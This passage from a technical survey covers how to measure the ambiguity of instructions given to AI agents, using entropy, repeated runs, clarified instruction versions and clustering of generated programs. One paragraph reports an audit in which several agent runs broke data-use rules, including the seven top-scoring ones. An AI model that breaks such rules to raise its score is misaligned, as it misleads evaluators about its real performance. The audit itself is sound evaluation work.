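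| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, at least 4 sequences | Number of questions | Correlation of sequences with accuracy, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 122 and 66 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 141 and 29 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 155 and 32 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 61 and 104 | −0.16 |

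Disagreement between runs is a warning sign of failure, which makes it harder to use as a measure of latitude. If ten runs of a step follow four different paths, the wording may permit all four, or the agent may not know how to proceed. We can't tell which from the number of paths alone.

The last column suggests that difficulty explains much of the pattern. Once Mehta adjusts for how often all four models got a question right, the relationship disappears for Claude and becomes weak for GPT-5 and Llama. The adjustment may go too far, since each model's own successes are part of the difficulty measure. Longer runs also have more points where they can diverge, and the number of sequences rose with the average number of steps for every model (rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74).

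Some of the spread seems to depend on the model. Mehta ranked the four models by how much their step counts varied, and the order was the same on HotpotQA as on 50 coding tasks. Claude varied least and Llama most. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Agreement doesn't rule out error either. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its runs followed at most two paths, compared with 25% of Llama's. The scoring marked some of these answers wrong only because they used a different form of a name, but most of those on hard questions were really wrong.

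### A step inside a longer plan

Most steps come after others, and what the agent did earlier changes what it finds. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much runs can differ as a result. Its 106 office tasks use 23 real business applications, such as accounting and customer-record systems, and most take more than 100 actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried a task about a workplace grievance three times from the same starting data and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10.

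Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to "bifurcation points", early decisions such as which application to open first or how to read an unclear form field. An agent that spends 50 actions on an unproductive approach may have too few left to recover. They rule out the environment as a cause because every run starts from identical data. This reasonably rules out differences in the data, but not slow pages or the numerical effects described above.

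In one case, an early mistake spread to later steps. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to create the company Arcturus Digital as a customer, then issue two invoices and record a payment. It also entered the name of the contact person, Elena Vasquez, and the accounting program created her as an individual customer instead. Everything that followed went to the wrong account. The check on the customer's record was worth only 1 point out of 33, but the agent lost 10 points because of the mistake. An operator who looked only at the invoices from several runs would see some issued to a person and others to a company, and the instruction to issue invoices would seem vaguer than it is.

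Runs can also differ without any mistake when an earlier step leaves them with different files. Suppose a plan has the steps "Free up some space on the staging server" and "Archive the old log files", and the server has 80 logs older than 30 days, 20 of which are older than 90 days. Half of the runs free up space by deleting those 20 logs, and the other half by clearing a software cache. In every run, the agent then compresses all remaining logs older than 30 days, so it archives 60 files in half of the runs and 80 in the other half. The archiving step has an entropy of 1 bit, even though the agent reads "old" the same way every time.

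In general, if $S$ is the state in which the step starts and $E$ is its execution, then

$$H(E) = H(E \mid S) + I(E; S)$$

The first term on the right is the average spread among runs that start from the same state. The second, the mutual information, is the part of the spread that comes from earlier steps. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit.

### Restarting from one saved state

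To remove the second term, the operator can run the plan once up to the step in question, save the state, and start every run from that copy. Shi and colleagues do this for whole tasks by keeping each application in a container, restoring it to a predefined state before every run, and locking the software versions, configuration files, starting data and startup scripts. To isolate one step, the operator needs a copy from the middle of the plan instead.

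The copy has to include everything the agent might rely on. The logs need their original dates and the server's clock needs its original time, because the agent may use both to work out which logs are old. The copy also includes the agent's conversation, which may contain earlier decisions. An agent that has just used a 30-day cutoff on another folder will probably use it again. Restoring the conversation measures how the agent handles the step at this point in the plan, while starting with an empty one measures how it handles the step alone. The operator should choose between them before starting.

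*AgentReplay* (2026) and a similar system replay recorded agent runs so that variation in live services doesn't obscure differences between servers. In a latitude measurement, a recording can bring the agent to the step being measured, but it can't replace live services during that step, because it has no response to a command that the recorded run never used.

Even when every run starts from the same saved state, a hosted model can change between runs, and sampling and mistakes can still make runs differ. The result also applies only to that state. In the example, if the agent has already deleted the logs older than 90 days, an agent that takes "old" to mean older than 90 days has nothing to archive, so the step no longer permits the same things. Repeating the measurement from two or three saved states shows whether the starting state affects the result.

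### A comparison step, repeats and a check

To see how much of the remaining spread is noise, the operator can write a fully specified version of the step, such as "Compress every file in /var/log last modified more than 30 days ago into /srv/archive, then delete the originals", and run it from the same state. In AM-Bench, 18% of the fully specified settings still had mixed results over three runs, so this baseline is unlikely to be zero. Let $R$ be the reading that the agent adopts. If the execution reveals the reading, then

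$$H(R) = H(E) - H(E \mid R)$$

The vague log-file step has an entropy of 1.57 bits. If nine of ten runs of the exact version match, the baseline is 0.47 bits. Subtracting it leaves about 1.1 bits for differences in how the vague wording is interpreted.

That subtraction assumes the agent is equally erratic under every reading, but the comparison step tests only one. The exact version may also be easier because it gives the agent more information, which had the largest effect on scores in Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments. If so, the baseline is too low, and some of the 1.1 bits reflect difficulty rather than latitude.

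Each version needs several runs, and more than most people would expect. Mehta uses a general bound on how far the share of runs in the most common group can be from its true value:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

For $k = 10$ runs and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is 0.43, and for 20 runs it is 0.30. The bound is conservative, but an exact calculation for six matching runs out of ten still gives a range of about 0.26 to 0.88. In the flight-delay study, comparisons based on three runs favored the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that reliable comparisons need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Alternating between the vague and exact versions also helps, because a busy afternoon or an unannounced model update then affects both. More runs reduce chance variation, but they don't correct a mistake or tendency that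 all the runs share.

Finally, the operator should discard runs that contradict the wording. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's audit is a good model because it covers every run, not just suspicious ones. Two automatic checks looked for forbidden uses of data in each finished program, and the researchers then read every flagged case. Ten of the 312 runs in the main set had broken the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Across the whole study, the researchers found seven flagged cases acceptable, although one was borderline. In that case, the agent had used the evaluation data to weight its training data, but without the labels that the rule protected. The researchers had to choose an interpretation of the rule to settle the case, and an operator checking runs against a word like "old" or "archive" would have to do so more often.

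Such a check won't catch every mistake. An agent that means to use a 30-day cutoff but miscounts and uses 35 has still archived old logs. That mistake does little harm to an estimate of latitude, because the wording permits a 35-day cutoff. Discarding failed runs can do more damage. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that results from completed runs can depend on which runs complete. Suppose that some runs take "archive" to mean moving the logs to long-term storage, and the agent doesn't have the password. All of those runs fail, and discarding them removes a permitted reading from the count.

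## Comparing a vague step with clarified versions of it

A single fully specified step, like the one in the previous section, shows how much the agent's behavior varies under only one reading of the vague step. A better design uses several clarified versions, each settling the open choices differently. The operator starts every run from the same saved state, with the same model and harness, and changes only the information in the instruction. If the agent's behavior differs between versions by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

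For the log-file step, one version might tell the agent to delete the originals after compressing them, and another might tell it to keep them. Some agent benchmarks vary instructions like this. AM-Bench has seven versions of each task, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 families of software operations tasks with 32 prompts each.

### Splitting the entropy in two

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this design into a calculation in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. Earlier methods trained several models and treated disagreement between them as a sign of missing knowledge, whereas Hou and colleagues kept one model and varied its input. They worked with questions and short instructions, but the same calculation applies to an agent's runs.

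First, a language model reads the input and writes a set of clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is "This country refers to the US." Second, the model under test answers several times with each clarification attached, and all the answers go into one pool. Let $C$ be the clarification and $Y$ the answer, or for an agent the execution. Then

$$H(Y) = I(Y; C) + \sum_c p(c)\, H(Y \mid C = c)$$

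The previous section applied the same identity to a step's starting state. Here it splits the pool's total entropy into the part the clarifications explain and the average entropy that remains once the clarification is known.

Suppose we compare runs only by whether the agent deletes the original logs. There are two equally likely clarifications of the step, one telling the agent to delete the logs and the other telling it to keep them. The agent deletes them in 90% of runs under the first and 10% under the second. It therefore deletes them in half of the pooled runs, which gives a total entropy of 1 bit. The runs under each clarification alone have an entropy of $-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits. The difference between the clarifications therefore accounts for about 0.53 bits, and the other 0.47 remain because the agent doesn't always follow the instruction.

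Now suppose one clarification specifies gzip compression and the other zip, and the agent deletes the originals in half of the runs under each.

| Clarifications | Share of runs that delete the originals | Total | Explained by the clarifications | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or keep the originals | 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Use gzip or zip | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

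The wording may well cause the second bit, even though the calculation attributes none of it to wording, because neither the step nor either clarification specifies what should happen to the originals. The zero shows only that the choice between these two clarifications made no difference to what happened to the originals. It would mean that none of this spread comes from the wording only if the clarifications covered all the readings the step leaves open.

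The total in this calculation is also the entropy of the clarified versions' pooled runs, which can differ from that of the original step's runs. If an agent always uses a 30-day cutoff when it receives the vague step, those runs have an entropy of 0. If it always follows the clarified versions, and there are three with equal weight and cutoffs of 7, 30 and 90 days, the pool has an entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, all of it from the differences between the versions. The design can therefore reveal readings that the agent would never choose by itself, but the result depends on who writes the clarifications.

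### What the clarifications have to cover

If the operator leaves out one of those three cutoffs, the explained part of the entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 1, and the remaining entropy doesn't show that a cutoff is missing. Running the original step alongside the clarified versions gives a partial check, because an execution that appears only in the original's runs suggests a missing reading. Automatically generated clarifications can also omit readings. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that they may pick one interpretation and so remove the ambiguity they should help to measure.

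A clarification can also be too vague. "Archive the log files older than 30 days" settles the cutoff but leaves open what happens to the originals, so any variation in how runs handle them adds to the remaining entropy and looks like noise. Hou and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to its own clarifications. The measured ambiguity dropped sharply, so the clarifications had settled much of what was open.

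The explained part also depends on how the clarified versions are weighted. If someone writes three paraphrases of the 30-day reading and one of the 90-day reading, the explained part is 0.81 bits instead of 1. For a vague word such as "old", it grows with the number of cutoffs someone writes, from 1 bit for two cutoffs to 3 bits for eight. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing parts of a step than for measuring latitude in absolute terms. The similarity-based diversity numbers described earlier would reduce this problem.

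In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) formally require a clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be valid for the original question. They treat clarifications with the same answer as equivalent. If every valid answer has at least one clarification, the groups of equivalent clarifications correspond one to one to the valid answers. The proof assumes this condition, which is the coverage assumption again.

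The second requirement is easy to break by accident. AmbigQA, a widely used set of questions labeled as ambiguous or clear, includes "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" Its annotators clarified this with versions limited to 2014, 2016 and 2017. Tang and colleagues rejected these versions because "latest" has one answer and the added years change the question. Similarly, "Archive the old web server logs" is a smaller task than the original log-file step, and hardly a reading of it. Such versions produce different executions, so they inflate the part of the variation that seems to come from wording.

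Tang and colleagues also distinguish a question's ambiguity from the part of that ambiguity a model can act on. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the newer film can only answer Johansson, however the question is clarified. Even the strongest model they tested could reliably give far fewer answers than the questions allowed. Their distinction is close to the one between a step's permitted set and an executor's distribution.

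### How well the method works

Hou and colleagues tested whether the explained part of the entropy distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. They had GPT-3.5 answer 200 questions from AmbigQA and GPT-4 write the clarifications. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one. They also built AmbigInst, a set of short instructions such as to sort a table of objects in ascending order, with no mention of what to sort by.

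| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers, no clarifications | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Generated clarifications | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| The dataset's own clarifications | 89.8% | 96.7% |

The first row shows the plain repeated-runs method with answers grouped by meaning, which does barely better than chance on AmbigQA. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B, where the entropy and the number of different answers both scored 54% on AmbigQA. One likely reason is that hard questions also make runs vary, as in Mehta's study.

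The last row suggests that the clarifications are the weak point, although the comparison is partly circular. AmbigQA counts a question as ambiguous when it has several clarified versions with different answers, so supplying those versions nearly supplies the label. AmbigInst has only 15 ambiguous and 10 clear instructions, each with about 15 inputs, and is easier for the method than most plans would be. Hou and colleagues removed inputs for which all clarifications gave the same answer, and open-ended tasks such as writing a report on a marketing campaign. They would probably have excluded a step like "Tidy up the build directory" as well.

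Even clear questions had some ambiguity by this measure. The average on AmbigQA was 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the ambiguous questions. Chance probably accounts for some of this, because small samples differ even when the clarifications have no effect. With $m$ clarifications, $k$ kinds of execution and $N$ runs in total, the explained part is too high by roughly

$$\frac{(m-1)(k-1)}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

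With five versions of a step, ten runs of each and four kinds of execution, the calculation would show an effect of about 0.17 bits even if the versions made no difference. An operator can check for this by randomly shuffling the runs among the versions and repeating the calculation. If the shuffled data often give a figure as large as the real data do, the clarifications may have had no effect.

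Newer models haven't improved the method's scores much. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B on AmbigQA, on questions about images, and on requests for database queries. GPT-OSS can't read images, so they tested only the other two models on those questions. Scores ranged from 56% to 72.0%, with Claude scoring highest on AmbigQA. That top score is almost the same as the original result with much older models, though the two samples of questions differ.

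Nahum and colleagues argue that comparing answers is an unreliable way to detect ambiguity. Two readings can lead to the same answer because the model doesn't know enough to tell them apart, which hides real ambiguity. Two clarifications with the same meaning can also lead to different answers because the model is sensitive to phrasing, so a clear question looks ambiguous. When they kept the clarifications fixed and replaced the answering model with a smaller one from the same family, the score on AmbigQA fell by up to 4.2 points. They therefore propose grouping the clarifications by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups, without generating answers. This method averaged 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers, and needed between 1/26 and 1/4 of the output tokens.

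Listing the readings works less well as a shortcut for measuring latitude, because an operator also needs to know whether the readings lead the agent to act differently. In Nahum and colleagues' example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Listing the readings is still an easy first step that shows which clarified versions are worth running.

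The best evidence that clarifying a question works better than repeating it comes from Tang and colleagues. They took 100 ambiguous questions with carefully checked answers and recorded which answers each model gave reliably when it received the clarified question. With GPT-5.5, fifty attempts at the original question found 58% of those answers on average, while Hou and colleagues' clarification method found 85%. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 67% and 76%. GPT-5.5 could evidently produce many answers that it seldom or never gave without clarification. The comparison somewhat favors the clarification method, because Tang and colleagues tuned its cutoff for each model and dataset. With GPT-5.5, the method also gave slightly more wrong answers (21% compared with 16%).

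The variation that remains after clarification is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues treat it as a rough estimate of what the model doesn't know, though they acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates knowledge gaps from the randomness of decoding. For an agent, the remaining variation includes both of these, the other sources of noise from the previous section, and any choice that the clarifications didn't settle.

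### Clarified instructions for computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, applied a simple version of the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. They rewrote the instructions for tasks from the OSWorld benchmark to make the success criteria explicit, then had three models attempt the original and rewritten versions of each task three times each.

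| Model | Single-run success, original | Single-run success, clarified | pass^3, original | pass^3, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

All three models became more reliable, but their runs did not necessarily become more alike. If a task goes from failing every time to succeeding every time, single-run success and pass^3 rise by the same amount and the spread between runs stays at zero. GPT-5's single-run success rose by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2, so most of its gain could come from such tasks. Kimi's single-run success rose by more than its pass^3. Only Claude's pass^3 rose by clearly more than its single-run success.

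A language model wrote the clarifications after reading the code that grades each task, and people made some corrections, so the clarifications steer the agent toward the one result the grader accepts. For example, one original instruction is to add the researcher Yann LeCun's Google Scholar entry to an existing spreadsheet. The clarified version gives the file's location and the address of his profile, lists the six columns in order, and specifies which of the page's figures to copy and where to find the link to a paper. Some of these details rule out other readings of the instruction, while others just make the task easier. Isolating the effect of wording would require a second clarified version that is equally detailed but specifies a different reasonable result, along with a grader that accepts that result.

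### Removing information from a complete instruction

*LHAW*, which researchers at Scale AI released in February 2026, works in the opposite direction, starting with a complete instruction and removing information from it. A language model first marks the pieces of information that could be removed and sorts them into four types.

| Type | What becomes unclear without it | An unclear instruction |
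|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Launch the campaign." |
| Constraint | Thresholds, limits and methods | "List top customers." |
| Input | Which file, data source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." |
| Context | Background knowledge, or whom and what the words refer to | "Send the report to the team." |

*LHAW* lists "vague action verbs" among the signs of an unclear goal. That fits plan steps well, because in a short step such as "Tidy up the build directory" the verb expresses nearly the whole goal. The researchers derived the four types from failures on 33 tasks and didn't test verbs separately, so the list is a hint about where to look for latitude, not a measure of how much a vague verb adds.

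The model also scores each piece for how important it is and how easily an agent could guess it. The pipeline removes one or two pieces at a time, favoring those that are important and hard to guess. It can delete them or replace them with vague or generic wording. In one task, the agent has to give a spreadsheet's header cells a sky-blue background (#87CEEB). Deletion leaves an instruction to change the background color, the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic one asks for "an appropriate color". The generic version lets the agent choose the color, while the vague one implies that the writer wants a particular shade but hasn't said which.

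An agent then attempts each altered task, usually three times. The pipeline sorts the tasks by the number of successes and the number of distinct terminal states. A terminal state here is the list of checkpoints that a run passed and failed. The counts below are for 233 altered tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company. These tasks were altered by deletion, and the agent used Gemini 3 Flash.

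| Class | Successes | Distinct terminal states | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Any number | 146 |
| Divergent | At least one | More than one | 54 |
| Benign | At least one | One | 15 |
| New task | None | One | 18 |

The agent did worse with vague replacement, which produced 173 outcome-critical, 39 divergent, 5 benign and 12 new tasks. The share of tasks with at least one success fell from 29.6% to 19.2%, compared with 27.5% under generic replacement. The researchers explain that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a gap could make them notice that something was missing and ask. This is a plausible warning for anyone who writes plans, since a vague phrase, unlike a gap, looks like an instruction. But the counts establish only that the agent failed more often, and all of the altered tasks come from just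 13 originals.

### LHAW's classes as a measure of latitude

The four classes don't work as a scale of latitude starting from benign, mainly because the checkpoints, like AM-Bench's checkers, still test against the original instruction. An agent told to use "an appropriate color" fails if it picks pale gray, even though the vague step allows that choice.

The definitions of outcome-critical and new task also overlap, since every task with no successes and one terminal state meets both. In practice, a language model decides between them, and it classes the task as new if all the runs reached the same answer and that answer satisfies the altered instruction. For example, cutting "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users" creates a valid new task. The procedure compares runs with the wording the agent actually received only at this point. But if three runs satisfy the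 altered instruction with three different answers, the task doesn't qualify as new. If all three also fail the original's checkpoints, the task counts as outcome-critical, even though three different valid answers are the clearest sign of latitude that three runs could give.

The label "outcome-critical" therefore doesn't indicate how many readings an instruction has. If the output file name is removed from an instruction, an agent can choose any name and will almost never choose the right one. Another instruction may have only two readings, with an agent that always picks the wrong one. In both cases, all three runs fail. The number of terminal states doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because three reports saved under three wrong names all fail the same checkpoint.

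The divergent class comes closest to measuring latitude, but it includes only tasks with at least one success, and plain mistakes can also put a task there. Vague replacement produced fewer divergent tasks than deletion (39 compared with 54), but it also left many more tasks with no success at all, so the lower count doesn't show that vague wording leaves less latitude.

Three runs are also too few for a stable result. If an agent finds the expected reading 20% of the time, it fails all three runs with a probability of $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, so the task is about equally likely to be labeled outcome-critical or divergent. With ten runs, the chance of no success falls to 11%. The researchers saw this instability when they reran the 85 TheAgentCompany tasks they had selected for their benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 7% of the outcome-critical tasks, all of which it had failed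 during sorting, and it failed all three runs on about 14% of the benign ones.

Some failures had nothing to do with the missing information. On 4 of the 13 original TheAgentCompany tasks, no reference model had ever fully succeeded, even with complete instructions. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on the complete versions was only 63%, weighted by how often each original appears among the outcome-critical tasks, so more than a third of these tasks came from originals it had failed anyway. The researchers were stricter with their other two benchmarks, accepting only tasks that every reference model could solve.

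The classes also depend on the model. In three attempts, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical tasks altered from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 26%.

The removal procedure is still useful without the classes, because it produces pairs of instructions that differ in one known piece of information. An operator could run both instructions in a pair ten or twenty times and group the runs by an equivalence rule that ignores the original's answer key. The operator could then add versions that specify other values there, such as gray or green headers, and apply Hou and colleagues' identity to the results. If the header color matches the instruction in nearly every run, the agent can carry out each of those readings. In that case, repeated runs of the vague version, which asks for "an appropriate color", missed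 any of those readings that the agent never chose.

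## Testing ambiguous requirements by clustering generated programs

Nearly every method so far has had trouble deciding whether two runs did the same thing. Programming tasks largely avoid this trouble. If the step is to write a function, each run produces a program, and anyone can run two programs on the same inputs and compare what they return. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, treat programs $f$ and $g$ as indistinguishable on a set of test inputs $X$ if

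$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for all } x \in X$$

This rule ignores variable names, layout and the choice of algorithm. It always divides the programs into groups, because it requires identical outputs rather than similar ones. Coding benchmarks come with tests of the intended behavior, so researchers can see which group, if any, does what the requirement's writer wanted.

### From one requirement to groups of programs

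The requirement "Return the values filtered by the list" can mean keeping the values that appear in the list or removing them. *Assessing the Impact of Requirement Ambiguity on LLM-based Function-Level Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which some programs that filter numbers "by" a threshold keep the numbers above it and others keep the rest.

To test the requirement, we sample ten programs from a model, generate inputs, run every program on every input, and group the programs whose outputs all match. In this invented example, seven programs keep the listed values and two remove them. The tenth keeps them but drops duplicates, because it converts the values to a set.

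| Values | List | Seven programs | Two programs | One program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8 | 5 | 5 | 3, 8 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 5, 8 | 5, 8 | 5, 5, 8 | 3 | 5, 8 |
| (none) | 5 | (none) | (none) | (none) |

Researchers call the entropy over such groups semantic entropy because it reflects differences in what the programs do, not how they are written. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.16 bits. Without the second input, the tenth program would join the first group and the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits. With only the third input, the entropy would be 0.

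The wording could mean either keeping or removing the listed values. Dropping repeats is probably a mistake, since it isn't part of the requirement. The 1.16 bits therefore reflect both latitude in the wording and error in the generated programs.

### ClarifyGPT

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this procedure to decide when a programming assistant should ask the user a question. A language model writes a few test inputs, and the tool makes many more by applying small changes suited to the data type, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. If any of the sampled programs give different outputs for the same input, the tool treats the requirement as ambiguous, so any semantic entropy above zero counts as ambiguity.

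The tool picks one program at random from each group and gives the selected programs to the model. The model looks for the part of the requirement that explains the differences between them and writes questions about it. For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", a question might be whether the order should be ascending or descending. The tool adds the answers to the requirement, and the model writes the final program.

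Mu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, whose descriptions average 14.5 words. The tool flagged 140 of them as ambiguous. Ten people answered its clarifying questions, three per problem, and the share of correct programs rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. If the whole gain came from the flagged problems, about 42 more of the 140 had a correct program. But the participants could see the tests and their expected outputs, so their answers could help the model even where the requirement was clear.

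A single faulty program is enough to trigger a question. If a requirement is unambiguous but 2% of programs contain a bug that the inputs expose, the probability that a sample of 20 programs includes at least one faulty program is $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. Sampling more programs makes these false alarms more likely.

### SpecFix

The rule can also miss real ambiguity. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a requirement to delete "repeating" connections from a graph. This can mean deleting every copy of a connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the others. The description included an example that fits only the first reading, yet all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. Their entropy was 0, so the requirement would have counted as unambiguous under ClarifyGPT's rule.

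SpecFix, the tool that Jia and colleagues built, therefore uses a second measure. Let $q(c)$ be the share of programs in group $c$, and $e(c)$ the share of the requirement's own examples that those programs get right. Example consistency is

$$\text{EC} = \sum_c q(c)\, e(c)$$

SpecFix leaves a requirement unchanged only if its entropy is 0 and its example consistency is 1. Otherwise it chooses a target program from the largest group that passes all the examples. If no group passes, it has the model repair a program from the largest group until that program passes. SpecFix then shows the model the target and the rejected programs, and asks for a minimal change to the requirement that fits the target and rules out the others. It samples 20 new programs to check the result, and repeats the process up to three times.

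In one case the requirement was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did both in order, as the example showed, while the other 90% changed the case of the consonants alone. SpecFix added the word "Additionally" between the two instructions, after which every program was correct. An automated version of ClarifyGPT asked five questions about the same requirement. Four of the questions were unrelated to the difference between the programs, and the success rate fell to zero.

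Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three models on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two sets of Python problems with extended tests. SpecFix changed about 24% of the requirements, and average single-attempt accuracy on those rose from 46% to 61%. Across all requirements, accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points. Entropy also fell, for example from 0.21 to 0.03 for GPT-4o on HumanEval+.

Most of the benefit came from the examples, however. GPT-4o's accuracy on HumanEval+ rose by 0.9% when SpecFix only reduced entropy, 4.2% when it only increased example consistency, and 6.8% when it did both. Making programs agree doesn't help much unless something indicates which reading the writer wants. SpecFix can also reach zero entropy by finding a wording that makes one model predictable, even if that wording still has several readings.

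### Orchid

Neither tool's results show directly how much of the disagreement between programs comes from the wording, because neither study started with clear and ambiguous versions of the same requirements. Yang and colleagues built such pairs for Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, the harder of the two and the one that makes more use of software libraries. Each task has its original description and four ambiguous versions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote and screened the 5,216 ambiguous versions, and the researchers checked the 1,312 for the first 328 tasks by hand.

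| Type in Orchid | Example | Two ways to program it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "contain given pattern" | Look for the exact text, or treat it as a search expression |
| Syntactic | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" | Return them sorted, or in any order |
| Semantic | "remove duplicate occurrences" | Turn 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 3 or into 1, 2, 3 |
| Vagueness | "return the product of the digits" | Multiply only the odd digits, or all of them |

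The conflict rate measures divergence as the share of program pairs that return different outputs for at least one input. Each requirement had five programs, which gave ten pairs.

| Model | HumanEval+ tasks, original | HumanEval+ tasks, ambiguous | BigCodeBench tasks, original | BigCodeBench tasks, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 26.2% |
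| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% | 28.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 47.6% |

The BigCodeBench columns cover the 164 tasks that the researchers checked. Ambiguous wording raised the conflict rate in nine of the ten comparisons, which is good evidence that wording can make programs diverge. But programs generated from the original requirements also diverged. For GPT-4 on the HumanEval+ tasks, the conflict rate on the original versions was half the rate on the ambiguous ones.

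Yang and colleagues mostly report these rates for the four types together. The only separate figure they give is for lexical ambiguity, which raised Qwen-2.5-Coder's conflict rate on the checked BigCodeBench tasks from 16.9% to 21.5%. The average over all four types was 28.1%, so the other three must have averaged about 30%.

They do report accuracy by type. The table gives the median fall in single-attempt accuracy across six models, in percentage points. A median is safer than a mean here because GPT-4 fell by 27 to 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks for every type of ambiguity, which suggests a cause other than the ambiguity, perhaps in how the researchers ran its programs.

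| Tasks | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164) | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| BigCodeBench, checked (164) | 5.5 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| BigCodeBench, unchecked (976) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Vagueness caused the largest drop for five of the six models on the HumanEval+ tasks, while semantic ambiguity mattered more on the BigCodeBench tasks. However, Orchid's "vagueness" means leaving out a necessary detail, which is underspecification. Orchid doesn't test words like "old", so it can't show whether their blurred boundaries produce a continuum of different programs.

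Accuracy can also fall without the programs diverging. The digit task originally asked for the product of the odd digits. Without the word "odd", nearly every programmer would multiply all the digits, and a model probably would too. Its programs would then all give the same outputs and fail the tests.

### Entropy as a sign of incorrect code

Other researchers use the same entropy to predict whether code is wrong. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, sampled five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that they describe as unambiguous. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed was about −0.5 for both easy and hard problems. They propose withholding code when entropy is above a threshold, and this policy made the right decision 81% of the time.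 They report a false positive rate of 0.01%, but a single error among all 831 problems would be 0.12%, and their other figures fit a rate of about 1%.

Their formula also differs from ordinary entropy because it adds up the logarithms without weighting them by probability, so rare programs affect it strongly. In one of their examples, a single program has 99.95% of the probability. The ordinary entropy is 0.007 bits, but their formula gives 7.4, and they conclude that the model is very uncertain.

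Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, used ordinary entropy and found stronger correlations of −0.60 to −0.74 for seven newer models. Mixing programs from two models usually strengthened the correlation. For Qwen3-8B, it strengthened from −0.67 to −0.74 when half the programs came from GLM4-9B, but GLM4-9B alone also reached −0.74.

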